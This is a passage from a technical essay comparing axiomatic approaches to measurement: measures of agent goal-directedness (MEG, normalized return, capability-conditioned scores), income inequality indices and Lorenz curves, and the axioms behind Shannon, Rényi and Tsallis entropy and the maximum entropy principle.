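Comparisons between tasks can reverse the ranking even with a single decision. Suppose policies A and B each face three actions, with different utilities.

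| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the three actions | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 |
| Probabilities of taking them | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of random behaviour | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| MEG (nats, maximum 1.10) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Normalized return (maximum 1) | 0.70 | 0.73 |

For policy A, the best model has β = log 8 and reproduces the behaviour exactly. For policy B, the best model has β = log 9 and gives the three actions probabilities 0.52, 0.42 and 0.06. Policy B always takes the middle action, so its MEG is log 0.42 − log ⅓ = 0.23. B is completely predictable, but the supposed goal predicts it poorly, because an agent pursuing that goal would take the best action at least as often as the middle one.

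The gap in normalized return is small here but easy to widen. If the middle action is worth 0.99, policy B's normalized return rises to 0.97, while its MEG rises only to 0.38, still below A's.

The disagreement is about whether success should count for less when a random agent would often do about as well. If the score is meant to be evidence of a goal, it should count for less, because B's result is weak evidence that B was aiming for it. If the score is meant to measure how fully the agent achieves the goal, it is hard to see why B should score lower because its task had two good options.

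A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a similar worry about Yudkowsky's measure. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world could score far higher than pressing the button next to it that delivers a taco, even though both are equally easy to press. MEG avoids this problem because it defines chance over actions, so a random agent presses each button half the time. The commenter also finds it odd that a score should depend so much on the surroundings, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. MEG depends on the surroundings in this way by design.

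### Axioms that would settle it

Adding two more axioms leaves normalized return as the only measure that satisfies them all, at least when there is one decision and every situation has a single best and a single worst action.

- Policies with the same expected utility in the same task get the same score.
- An agent that follows the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise acts at random, gets λ times the best policy's score. The same holds for the worst policy.

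The mouse that reaches the cheese with probability 0.8 shows why, because its policy is equivalent to heading for the cheese with probability 0.6 and otherwise moving at random (0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8). The mixing axiom therefore requires its score to be 0.6 times the maximum, or 0.42. The equal-utility axiom requires every other policy with an expected utility of 0.6 to have the same score. This argument works for any policy, because some mixture always has the same expected utility. The proportion λ in that mixture is the policy's normalized return.

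Together with MEG's three properties, these axioms therefore leave only one measure, normalized return. MEG satisfies the equal-utility axiom but breaks the mixing axiom, since it gives the 0.8 mouse only 28% of the maximum. Someone who thinks of MEG as a measure of evidence has a good reason to reject the mixing axiom, because an agent that pursues a goal 60% of the time need not provide 60% as much evidence of it. The theorem shows what one has to accept to prefer normalized return, but it doesn't settle which measure is better.

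### Comparing an agent with its own best

The equal-utility axiom looks harmless, but the definition that Everitt and colleagues propose violates it. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(u − u₀) / (u_c − u₀),

where u_c is the best expected return that any policy with the agent's own level of relevant capability achieves. This is normalized return with a different top to the scale. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its capabilities, even if it doesn't solve the task. A negative score means that it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that somebody has underestimated its capabilities.

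Suppose one mouse's nose identifies the cheese's side correctly only 60% of the time, and the mouse always goes where its nose points. Its expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the most it can get with that nose. Two other mice have perfect noses but don't always follow them.

| Mouse | Expected utility | Best it could do | MEG (nats) | Normalized return | Capability-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
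| Weak nose, always follows it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, follows it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Perfect nose, follows it 60% of the time | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weak-nosed mouse gets the top capability-conditioned score and ties for last on the other two measures. The mouse that follows a perfect nose 60% of the time finds the cheese exactly as often as the weak-nosed mouse, but its capability-conditioned score is 0.2.

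The desideratum that separates the definitions is that an agent making full use of its capabilities should get the highest score, however weak they are. No measure can satisfy it using only the task and the agent's behaviour in it, because two of these mice have the same task and behave identically. The capability-conditioned score has a different domain from MEG because it also depends on what the agent could have done. It has none of MEG's three properties as stated. It can be negative, reversing the utility function reverses its sign, and it is undefined when the agent has no influence.

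There is a good case for the extra information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that had to find its way to a goal in a grid. It made the best move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. Comparing its moves only with the optimal policy would suggest that it was less goal-directed in those grids, when it may just have found them harder. The extra information also matters to anyone worried about what a strongly goal-directed but weak system will do once it becomes more capable. It matters less to someone who only wants to know how strongly present behaviour points to a goal.

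The analyst's choice of model can partly hide this disagreement. The table uses a model in which the mouse's decision responds directly to the cheese's true side. If the analyst adds a variable for the smell and lets the decision respond only to that, following the smell becomes the only optimal policy. The weak-nosed mouse's behaviour hasn't changed, but its MEG rises from 0.02 to the maximum of 0.69 and its normalized return from 0.2 to 1, because its weak nose now counts as part of the environment rather than part of the agent.

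Capability is also hard to measure independently. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing an agent on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used the skills it showed. This assumes that subtasks require less goal-directedness than the whole task. If a mouse with a perfect nose were as half-hearted in a separate smell test as in the full task, the analyst might conclude that it had a weak nose and give it a score of 1.

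The capability-conditioned score is undefined when an agent can do no better than chance. A mouse whose nose is right only half the time has an expected utility of 0 whatever it does with the information, so its score is 0/0. MEG and normalized return both give this mouse 0 if the model uses the cheese's true side. When an agent can do only slightly better than chance, the capability-conditioned score is defined but very sensitive to estimation error. If the best the mouse could do is 0.02 and the analyst estimates 0.01, a mouse doing its best scores 2 instead of 1.

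Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable. They suggest that accounting for capability could, in theory, handle cases like this, but the formula as written gives 0/0 for the stone too.

Choosing a value by convention doesn't fully solve the problem. The mouse with the useless nose behaves exactly like a random mouse, so it should score 0 if random behaviour always scores 0. It also makes full use of its capabilities, so it should score 1 if full use always scores 1. A measure can satisfy both requirements only if its domain excludes agents that can do no better than chance.

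## See where the remaining measures agree: income inequality

Economists who measure income inequality face the same difficulty as the inventors of MEG, because infinitely many indices satisfy the properties they agree on. They responded by working out which comparisons give the same result under all of those indices.

### Four axioms

Most of the field accepts four axioms.

- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter who has which income, so (2, 2, 8) and (8, 2, 2) are equally unequal.
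- **Population replication.** Merging identical copies of a population leaves inequality unchanged, so (2, 2, 8) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8) are equally unequal.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every income by the same positive number leaves inequality unchanged.
- **The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle.** Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality, as long as the recipient doesn't end up richer than the donor.

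An index is admissible here if it satisfies all four axioms. The first three specify only when two distributions are equally unequal, so an index that gives every country a score of zero satisfies them. The transfer principle excludes that index because it requires the score to fall after certain transfers from richer to poorer people. This principle is also used in a recent metric of human power.

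It also excludes some measures that people use. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, consider ten people, nine with $1 each and one with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income rises from 1.80 to 2.28 (using base-10 logarithms), as if inequality had increased. Another common measure is the average distance of incomes from the mean, as a share of the mean. It is 0.4 for incomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and still 0.4 after two transfers of 10 from richer to poorer people turn them into 30, 30, 70 and 70.

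### The Lorenz curve

A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that the poorest 10% of people receive, the poorest 20%, and so on. In (2, 2, 8), the poorest third receives 17% of the income and the poorest two thirds receive 33%. In (1, 5, 6), those shares are 8% and 50%. The first curve is higher at one third and lower at two thirds, so the two curves cross.

The central theorem is that every admissible index rates one distribution as less unequal than another exactly when the first's Lorenz curve is somewhere above the second's and nowhere below it. If the curves cross, some admissible indices rank the two distributions one way and some the other. Tony Atkinson made this connection in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, 2017).

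The proof first uses replication and scale invariance to give the two populations the same size and mean income. By the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem, one distribution then has the higher curve exactly when a series of transfers from richer to poorer people can produce it from the other. Each transfer lowers every admissible index, so all the admissible indices agree.

The example shows why the axioms can't rank two distributions whose curves cross. If the richest person in (2, 2, 8) gives 2 to one of the others, the result is (2, 4, 6), and inequality falls. If the poorest person then gives 1 to the person in the middle, the result is (1, 5, 6), and inequality rises. The axioms determine the direction of each change but not which change is larger.

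### Three indices and a reversal

For n people with incomes x₁, …, xₙ and mean μ, the best-known admissible indices are

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ),

Theil = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) log(xᵢ/μ),

Atkinson = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)) / μ.

The Gini index is half the average gap between two people's incomes, as a share of the mean. Atkinson's index is based on a judgment about which income, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good for social welfare as the actual distribution. The index is how far that income falls below the mean, as a share of the mean. Its parameter ε, which must be positive, is called inequality aversion. When ε is 1, the equally good income is the geometric mean. When ε is 2, the distribution (1, 5, 6) is only as good as everyone having 2.20, which is 45% below the mean of 4.

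| Index | (2, 2, 8) | (1, 5, 6) | Less unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.333 | 0.278 | (1, 5, 6) |
| Theil | 0.231 | 0.180 | (1, 5, 6) |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.102 | (1, 5, 6) |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.206 | 0.223 | (2, 2, 8) |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.333 | 0.451 | (2, 2, 8) |

The Atkinson ranking flips when ε is about 0.75. Above that value, the poorest person's loss outweighs everything else.

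Atkinson suggested a way to think about ε. Suppose one person has twice the income of another and gives them $1, but administrative costs use up part of it. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 2^(−ε) dollars arrives. This minimum is 25 cents when ε is 2 and about 59 cents at the value of ε where the ranking flips. So someone who would insist on 70 cents should call (1, 5, 6) less unequal, and someone who would settle for 30 cents should call it more unequal. They disagree about how much the poorest matter, and further study of the two distributions won't settle that.

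The Gini index has no parameter to set, but using it still involves a judgment of this kind. The effect of a transfer on the Gini depends on how many people's incomes lie between the donor's and the recipient's, so transfers in the crowded middle of a typical distribution affect it most.

### Twelve countries

Schwartz and Winship compared Lorenz curves for 12 countries around 1950, using figures from the economist Simon Kuznets. The curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs, so the four axioms could rank only the other 16. For example, Great Britain was less unequal than the Netherlands, West Germany, Barbados, Ceylon and Mexico, but the axioms could not rank Denmark or Sweden against any other country on the list.

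India and the United States are one of the unsettled pairs. The poorest fifth received a larger share of total income in India (7.8%) than in the United States (4.8%), but so did the richest twentieth (33.5% in India and 20.4% in the United States).

| ε | India | United States | Less unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.130 | United States |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.242 | United States |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.420 | India |
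| 4 | 0.475 | 0.605 | India |

The flip comes at an ε of about 1.75. Empirical estimates of ε don't help much, because they fall on both sides of that value. Schwartz and Winship report that surveys of well-being at different incomes gave values between 0.5 and 0.75, while a review of consumer behaviour found values from 0 to 10, mostly around 2.

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is also admissible, and Schwartz and Winship found that it disagreed with the Gini on only 10 of the 66 pairs. An analyst who tried only those two indices would have thought the other 56 comparisons were safe, but the axioms supported only 16 of them.

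### Adding an axiom

One way to settle more comparisons is to add an axiom. Analysts often want to know how much of a country's inequality lies within its regions and how much between them. Additive decomposability requires total inequality to equal a weighted sum of the inequality within each group, plus the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's mean income. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived every measure with this property, under fairly weak restrictions. Those that don't depend on the mean income form a family with one parameter, α, now called the generalized entropy family:

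GE(α) = [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ] / (α(α − 1)).

Setting α to 2 gives half the square of the coefficient of variation. The formula would divide by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, but it has a limit at each. The limit at 1 is the Theil index above, and the limit at 0 is a second index by Theil, the average of log(μ/xᵢ).

The Gini is not in this family. Suppose one region has incomes of (2, 2, 8) and a second has two people with incomes of 2 each. If the first region's incomes change to (1, 5, 6) and the second's stay the same, the first region's mean is unchanged and its Gini falls from 0.333 to 0.278. Yet the Gini for all five people rises from 0.300 to 0.325, because it also depends on the gaps between people in different regions, which have grown. The Theil index for all five falls from 0.223 to 0.185. The first region has three quarters of the income, so the total changes from 0.75 × 0.231 + 0.050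 to 0.75 × 0.180 + 0.050, where 0.231 and 0.180 are the first region's own Theil index before and after the change, and 0.050 is the inequality between the regions.

Relaxing the new axiom a little allows few additional indices. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) requires only that total inequality can be calculated from each group's size, mean and inequality. Every index that meets this requirement is still an increasing function of an additively decomposable one. Atkinson's indices qualify, because the Atkinson index with inequality aversion ε ranks distributions exactly as GE(1 − ε) does.

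Which measures count as decomposable depends on how the axiom is worded. In *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, Foster and Shneyerov (1999) defined the within-group and between-group parts with a generalized mean instead of the ordinary one. Their definition admits a two-parameter family of measures that includes the variance of logarithms. This variance is the square of the measure that rose when the millionaire gave away half the money, so it rises too. A measure can therefore be decomposable in this form and still violate the transfer principle.

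Shorrocks's result is a proper characterization theorem, and it excludes the Gini coefficient, the most widely used index. But the remaining parameter, α, is Atkinson's inequality aversion in another form, so indices within the family can still rank (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6) differently. Even Theil's two indices do so. (1, 5, 6) is less unequal on the first but more unequal on the second, where it scores 0.253 against 0.231. The theorem also does little to settle the ranking of Kuznets's countries. By Schwartz and Winship's count, 46 of the 50 pairs with crossing Lorenz curves cross exactly once, and the ranking of any such pair flips at some value of α.

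Another possible addition is Kolm's principle of diminishing transfers, under which a transfer from a richer to a poorer person a fixed amount apart reduces inequality more when both are poorer. This settles some crossing pairs. Moving 1 from the person with 5 to the person with 1 turns (1, 5, 6) into (2, 4, 6), and moving 1 from the person with 4 to the person with 6 then gives (2, 3, 7). The second step reverses an equalizing transfer from a person with 7 to a person with 3. Both equalizing transfers are between people 4 apart, but the first is between poorer people, so (2, 3, 7) must be less unequal than (1, 5, 6). The Gini is 0.278 for both distributions, so it violates the principle. The pair (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6) remains unsettled, because Atkinson indices that rank it in opposite ways satisfy the principle.

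### Do people accept the axioms?

Kolm objected to scale invariance. After the general strike of 1968, French employers raised all pay by 13%, and many low-paid workers felt cheated because they thought inequality had increased. A scale-invariant index would show no change, although 13% of a large salary is far more money than 13% of a small one. Kolm instead required that adding the same amount to every income leave inequality unchanged. Doubling the incomes (2, 2, 8) leaves the Gini at 0.333, although the gap between rich and poor grows from 6 to 12. Adding 4 to each of the original incomes instead halves the Gini to 0.167, although the gap stays at 6.

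Kolm called the two positions rightist and leftist, and proposed centrist measures between them. Most researchers have adopted the rightist position, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*. The choice makes no difference when comparing distributions with the same mean, such as (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6), but it can change which comparisons between rich and poor countries are settled.

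Many people reject the transfer principle, though it seems much safer. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, gave students a questionnaire that tested the standard axioms with both numerical examples and verbal statements. Neither the transfer principle nor decomposability was universally accepted. Support for the transfer principle was especially low when the transfer didn't involve the richest or poorest person.

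Students might not be typical, but a later experiment on a representative sample had a similar result. In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked 1,028 French participants to compare pairs of income distributions. Their answers agreed with the transfer principle in only 38% of cases. Confusion explains only part of this, since the figure was still just 52% among participants who answered all four comprehension questions correctly.

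One can sensibly reject the principle. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third gives 1 to the second. Those two are now closer together, but the poorest person has fallen further behind the next poorest, and the richest has contributed nothing. Aymeric and Magdalou also tested transfers in which everyone poorer than a recipient gains at least as much and everyone richer than a donor gives at least as much. In 62% of cases, participants agreed that these transfers reduce inequality.

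Replacing the transfer principle with this weaker version would admit more indices and settle fewer comparisons. The change from (1, 2, 5, 6) to (1, 3, 4, 6) is now an improvement on every admissible index. Under the weaker version, admissible indices could differ on whether it is one, because that version applies only when the poorest person gains.

In the same experiment, Aymeric and Magdalou estimated how much weight each participant gave to people at different ranks. The median participant's weights almost matched the Gini's, even though the Gini obeys the principle that most answers violated. So evidence that people's answers violate an axiom does not necessarily count against using an index that obeys it to represent the middle of their opinion.

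### Living with an incomplete ranking

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that the right ranking of income distributions may be a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs uncompared. Inequality involves several considerations, and when they conflict there may be no fact about which distribution is more unequal. An index that always gives an answer would then be more precise than the idea it measures. Sen proposed building this ordering by taking a set of reasonable indices and asserting only the rankings on which they all agree.

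Sen's argument is persuasive for reporting, but less so for someone who has to act. Sixteen comparisons out of 66 is not many, and even for those the Lorenz curves don't show how much more unequal one country is. A government still has to choose between two tax reforms when their curves cross. It can rule out some values of ε instead of relying on a single arbitrary index. If nobody involved would accept a transfer that delivered less than 35 cents of each dollar, then ε is at most about 1.5, and the United States of 1950 was less unequal than India by every remaining Atkinson index. Schwartz and Winship similarly recommend trying a range of values when unsure. The reader can then see which results depend on the choice.

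### A partial ordering of agents

None of MEG's three properties resembles the transfer principle, so ranking agents requires another axiom. A natural one is that a policy with higher expected utility scores higher than another in the same task, provided both do at least as well as chance. MEG and the adapted version of normalized return both satisfy it.

Those two measures rank policies A and B in opposite orders. We can compare A and B with two new policies, C and D. Policies A and C choose among actions worth 1, 0 and 0, while B and D choose among actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.

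| Policy | Probabilities of the three actions | MEG (nats) | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1 |

The axioms determine the order of four of the six pairs. A ranks above C, and D above B, because the first in each pair has a higher expected utility than the second in the same task. D also ranks above A and C, because a uniquely best policy gets the maximum score and A and C score below it.

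The measures disagree about A and B, so the order of that pair remains unsettled. Both rank B above C, but this ranking is less secure than the other four because the axioms don't connect middling scores in one task with middling scores in another. For example, an index could use normalized return for tasks with only two distinct payoffs and its tenth power for all others, multiplying by log 3 in both cases to match MEG's maximum. It would satisfy every axiom on the list, yet give C 40% of the maximum and B only 4%. Nobody would propose such an index, but excluding it requires an argument about how to compare success in different tasks, which the axioms don't address.

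An honest report would therefore rank D above A, A above C, and D above B, and leave B unranked against A and C. This ranking depends on excluding the capability-conditioned score of Everitt and colleagues, which puts C above A if C's policy is the best its agent can manage and A's agent could have done better.

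## Find the axiom that fixes the formula: entropy

Four axioms left economists with infinitely many inequality indices, but the axioms for entropy leave a single formula, apart from the choice of unit. One of these axioms largely determines the formula. Changing that axiom gives a different formula, so the case for entropy depends largely on whether the axiom suits the purpose. This matters for MEG, which uses entropy to model how an agent pursues a goal imperfectly.

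### Uncertainty in stages

In 1948 Claude Shannon looked for a measure H of how uncertain an outcome is, given only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He required H to have three properties.

- **Continuity.** H changes continuously as the probabilities change.
- **Monotonicity.** When all outcomes are equally likely, H is higher if there are more of them.
- **The chain rule.** If a choice consists of two successive choices, H for the whole is H for the first stage plus the average H of the second stage, weighted by how likely each second stage is to arise.

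Suppose a mouse takes one of three tunnels with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. We can also describe it as first choosing between tunnel one and the other two, with probability ½ each, and then, if it rejects tunnel one, choosing between the others with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. The chain rule requires both descriptions to give the same answer:

H(½, ⅓, ⅙) = H(½, ½) + ½ H(⅔, ⅓).

In bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2, this is 1.46 = 1 + ½ × 0.92.

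The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Picking one of mn outcomes is the same as picking one of m groups and then one of its n members, so by the chain rule, the score for mn is the sum of the scores for m and n. Together with monotonicity, this implies that the score for n outcomes is K log n for some positive constant K, as in the earlier theorem about equally good options.

For unequal probabilities, imagine that the mouse draws one of six tickets. Three send it to tunnel one, two to tunnel two and one to tunnel three. The uncertainty about the ticket is log 6. By the chain rule, it is also the uncertainty about the tunnel plus the average uncertainty about the ticket once we know the tunnel:

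log 6 = H(½, ⅓, ⅙) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1.

H is the only unknown here, so it must be 2.58 − 0.79 − 0.33 = 1.46 bits. The same subtraction works for any fractional probabilities and gives −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Continuity extends the formula to probabilities that aren't fractions.

Aleksandr Khinchin's version of the axioms, which Korbel (2026) sets out in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, replaces Shannon's monotonicity axiom with two others, that uncertainty is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely and that adding an impossible outcome doesn't change it. As Korbel words them, the axioms allow an index that gives every distribution zero. Korbel's theorem excludes this index by assuming that the constant K is positive, whereas Shannon's monotonicity axiom rules it out directly.

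The continuity axiom matters much less than the chain rule. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, surveys decades of attempts to weaken continuity. One theorem assumes a chain rule that merges two outcomes at a time, symmetry for three outcomes, and that H is bounded. Some condition like boundedness is still necessary, because other formulas also satisfy the axioms if H is required to be positive instead of bounded.

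### Changing the chain rule

The chain rule implies additivity, which says that the uncertainty about two independent things is the sum of the uncertainties about each. Additivity is easier to accept, and it may look like the same idea. But it is weaker, and Alfréd Rényi found a whole family of additive measures:

H_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α), where α is positive and not 1.

For independent sources, the sums of powers multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. As α grows, the most likely outcome counts for more, and the formula approaches min-entropy, −log p_max, where p_max is the probability of that outcome.

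Of these measures, only Shannon entropy satisfies the chain rule. For the mouse in the tunnels, the min-entropy is 1 bit because the most likely tunnel has probability ½. Calculating it in stages by the chain rule would give 1 + ½ × 0.58 = 1.29 bits.

Additivity alone admits still more measures, such as the average of Shannon entropy and min-entropy. According to Csiszár, two further conditions single out Rényi's family. The measure must be a generalized mean of the values −log pᵢ, obtained by transforming them, averaging the results and reversing the transformation. For two outcomes, it must also approach zero as one becomes certain.

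We can also recover Shannon entropy by keeping additivity and requiring subadditivity, which says that two things together are never more uncertain than the sum of their separate uncertainties. With symmetry, continuity for two outcomes and the axiom about impossible outcomes, this leaves only Shannon's formula. Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing of the characterizations. Min-entropy violates subadditivity. Suppose a mouse makes two turns. It goes left–left, left–right or right–left with probability 0.3 each, and right–right with probability 0.1. Each turn on its own is a left with probability 0.6, so it has a min-entropy of 0.737 bits, and the two sum to 1.474 bits. The pair has a min-entropy of 1.737 bits, which is more than that sum.

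One can also keep the chain rule but change its weights. If each second stage counts in proportion to the q-th power of its probability, the result is the family that physicists call Tsallis entropy, although Havrda and Charvát introduced it in information theory in 1967:

S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1), where q is positive and not 1.

The case q = 2 shows why one might want the altered weights. Here S₂ = 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the probability that two independent draws differ. Two mice in the tunnels make different choices at the first stage with probability ½. Otherwise they differ only if both reject tunnel one, with probability ¼, and then choose different tunnels, with probability 4/9. The total is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.61. Both mice must reach the second stage for it to matter, so its weight is ½ squared, and Shannon's weight of ½ would give the wrong probability.

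Tsallis entropy isn't additive. At q = 2, a fair coin has a Tsallis entropy of 0.5, but two independent fair coins have 0.75 rather than 1. For any given q, though, Tsallis entropy ranks distributions exactly as the Rényi entropy of order q does, because each is an increasing function of the other.

The modified chain rule also has a characterization theorem, and Csiszár notes that this one needs no continuity or boundedness condition. Shannon entropy is therefore unique under one list of axioms and S₂ is unique, up to a constant, under another, so uniqueness can't be the reason to prefer either.

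### Which question the number answers

All the Rényi entropies rise when probabilities become more equal, much as the inequality indices all fall when money is transferred from rich to poor. They can rank two distributions differently when neither is plainly more even, as with a fair coin and a source that has one outcome of probability 0.6 and four of probability 0.1.

| Measure (bits) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | What it depends on |
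|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 2.32 | How many outcomes are possible |
| Shannon entropy | 1 | 1.77 | How many binary digits are needed to record a long run |
| Order 2 | 1 | 1.32 | How often two independent draws match |
| Min-entropy | 1 | 0.74 | How often the best single guess is right |

The ranking flips at an order of about 3.8. The coin should count as more uncertain for someone who gets one guess, since the best guess about the other source is right 60% of the time, but as less uncertain for someone who has to store the results, since each toss takes only one binary digit.

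For the second source, a simple code uses 0 for the common outcome and 100, 101, 110 and 111 for the rest. It averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 digits per outcome. By Shannon's coding theorem, encoding longer blocks can bring the average arbitrarily close to 1.77, but no code allowing exact recovery can average less.

In a long run, each outcome almost certainly occurs in about its expected proportion. A run of N outcomes with those proportions has a probability of roughly 2^(−HN), so there are roughly 2^(HN) such runs, and numbering them takes about HN binary digits. For 1,000 outcomes from this source, that is about 1,770 digits, compared with 2,322 to number every possible run.

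Shannon thought the axioms lent his definitions some plausibility, but he didn't rest his theory on them. He wrote, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." One such implication is the coding theorem, which gives entropy a meaning that someone who has never heard of the chain rule can check by designing codes.

Other entropies have justifications of this kind too. Csiszár mentions uses of Rényi entropies in random search, in cryptography and in coding where the penalty for a codeword grows exponentially with its length. But he knows of only one case where an axiomatic approach produced a new information measure of practical interest, Havrda and Charvát's, and only one where it started research that found a use for a previously insignificant measure, Rényi's. He does credit the axiomatic work with proving that measures with certain desirable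 combinations of properties don't exist.

### Maximum entropy as a rule of inference

MEG uses entropy through the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957 as a way to infer a distribution from partial information. Axioms that defend the principle must therefore describe good inference rather than good measurement.

John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered one in 1980. In the form that Jizba and Korbel (2018) give in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, the axioms are:

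- **Uniqueness.** There is one answer.
- **Invariance.** Relabelling the outcomes only relabels the probabilities.
- **Subset independence.** It doesn't matter whether one treats separate groups of outcomes through their own conditional distributions or through the full distribution.
- **System independence.** It doesn't matter whether one handles independent information about independent systems separately or jointly.
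- **Maximality.** With no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon entropy satisfied their axioms. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy…"* (1983), they acknowledged that the original axioms weren't enough to prove this when the outcomes are discrete. They added the requirement that an estimate should not change if it already fits the new information. For a uniform starting estimate, this gives the maximality axiom.

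Uffink (1995) raised a more serious objection in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* He argued that the uniqueness proofs were flawed or rested on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that the reasonable part of the axioms permits maximizing any Rényi entropy of positive order.

Jizba and Korbel retrace the argument one axiom at a time. Uniqueness, invariance and subset independence force the entropy to be a sum of separate terms, Σ g(pᵢ), or something that ranks distributions the same way. System independence narrows this to Σ pᵢ^q. Maximality then requires q to be positive, which leaves

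U_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

with Shannon entropy as the case where q approaches 1. Any increasing function of U_q selects the same distribution, so Rényi and Tsallis entropies with the same parameter make the same inferences. To get Shannon entropy alone, one has to add what Jizba and Korbel call strong system independence, under which separate systems can be treated as statistically independent.

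Two mice in separate rooms show what that addition does. Each finds its cheese 80% of the time, and nothing else is known.

| Entropy maximized | Both find it | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Order 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If we maximize Shannon entropy, the probability that the mice fail together is the product of their separate probabilities of failing. If we maximize the entropy of order 2 instead, we conclude that they never fail together, although we have no evidence of a connection between them.

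Pressé and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, object to this. They argue that the inferred probabilities of two events should multiply when the data don't couple them, and that Tsallis entropy violates this requirement. Constantino Tsallis replied that this reading of the axioms may not suit strongly correlated systems. Jizba and Korbel add that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that the systems are uncorrelated. In their view, Shore and Johnson introduced the multiplication rule as an extra assumption.

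They also give an example in which Shannon entropy seems to do worse. For a certain measurement on two quantum particles, maximizing Shannon entropy can imply that the particles are entangled, a quantum form of correlation, even though an unentangled state fits the measured value equally well. Entropies of order 2 and above avoid this.

Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, claimed that Rényi entropy violates the Shore–Johnson axioms after all. Jizba and Korbel replied in a comment (2019) that they found no violation. Whether Rényi entropy satisfies the axioms depends largely on how one reads system independence. In his 2026 review, Korbel describes the original axiom as requiring only that joint and separate analyses give the same probabilities for each system, which he says permits the whole family.

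Taken literally, even that requirement excludes some orders. Suppose one system has outcomes worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and an average of 0.9, while an unrelated system succeeds with probability 0.8. Maximizing the entropy of order ½ for the first system alone gives its worst outcome a probability of 0.0429. Maximizing it for both systems together gives 0.0438. The difference is small, but the axiom allows none, and Shannon entropy gives 0.0263 either way. If the information includes the systems' independence, every order satisfies the axiom, because U_q for two independent systems is the product of their separate values.

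Recent work mostly accepts the larger family and focuses on how to choose within it. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) generalizes Khinchin's axioms so that they lead to the same family as the axioms of inference. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners to consider alternatives to Shannon entropy when a system is strongly correlated. In *Learn your entropy from informative data*, Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023) add an axiom that a uniform distribution, which is completely uninformative, should reveal nothing about the right value of q.

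Pressé and colleagues seem to have the better case when the analyst is reasoning from ignorance. A rule has to return some joint distribution for the two mice, and "never fail together" is a much odder guess than independence. If the analyst knows that two systems interact, another entropy may be a convenient way to include that information, but the choice of q then needs support from data about the interaction.

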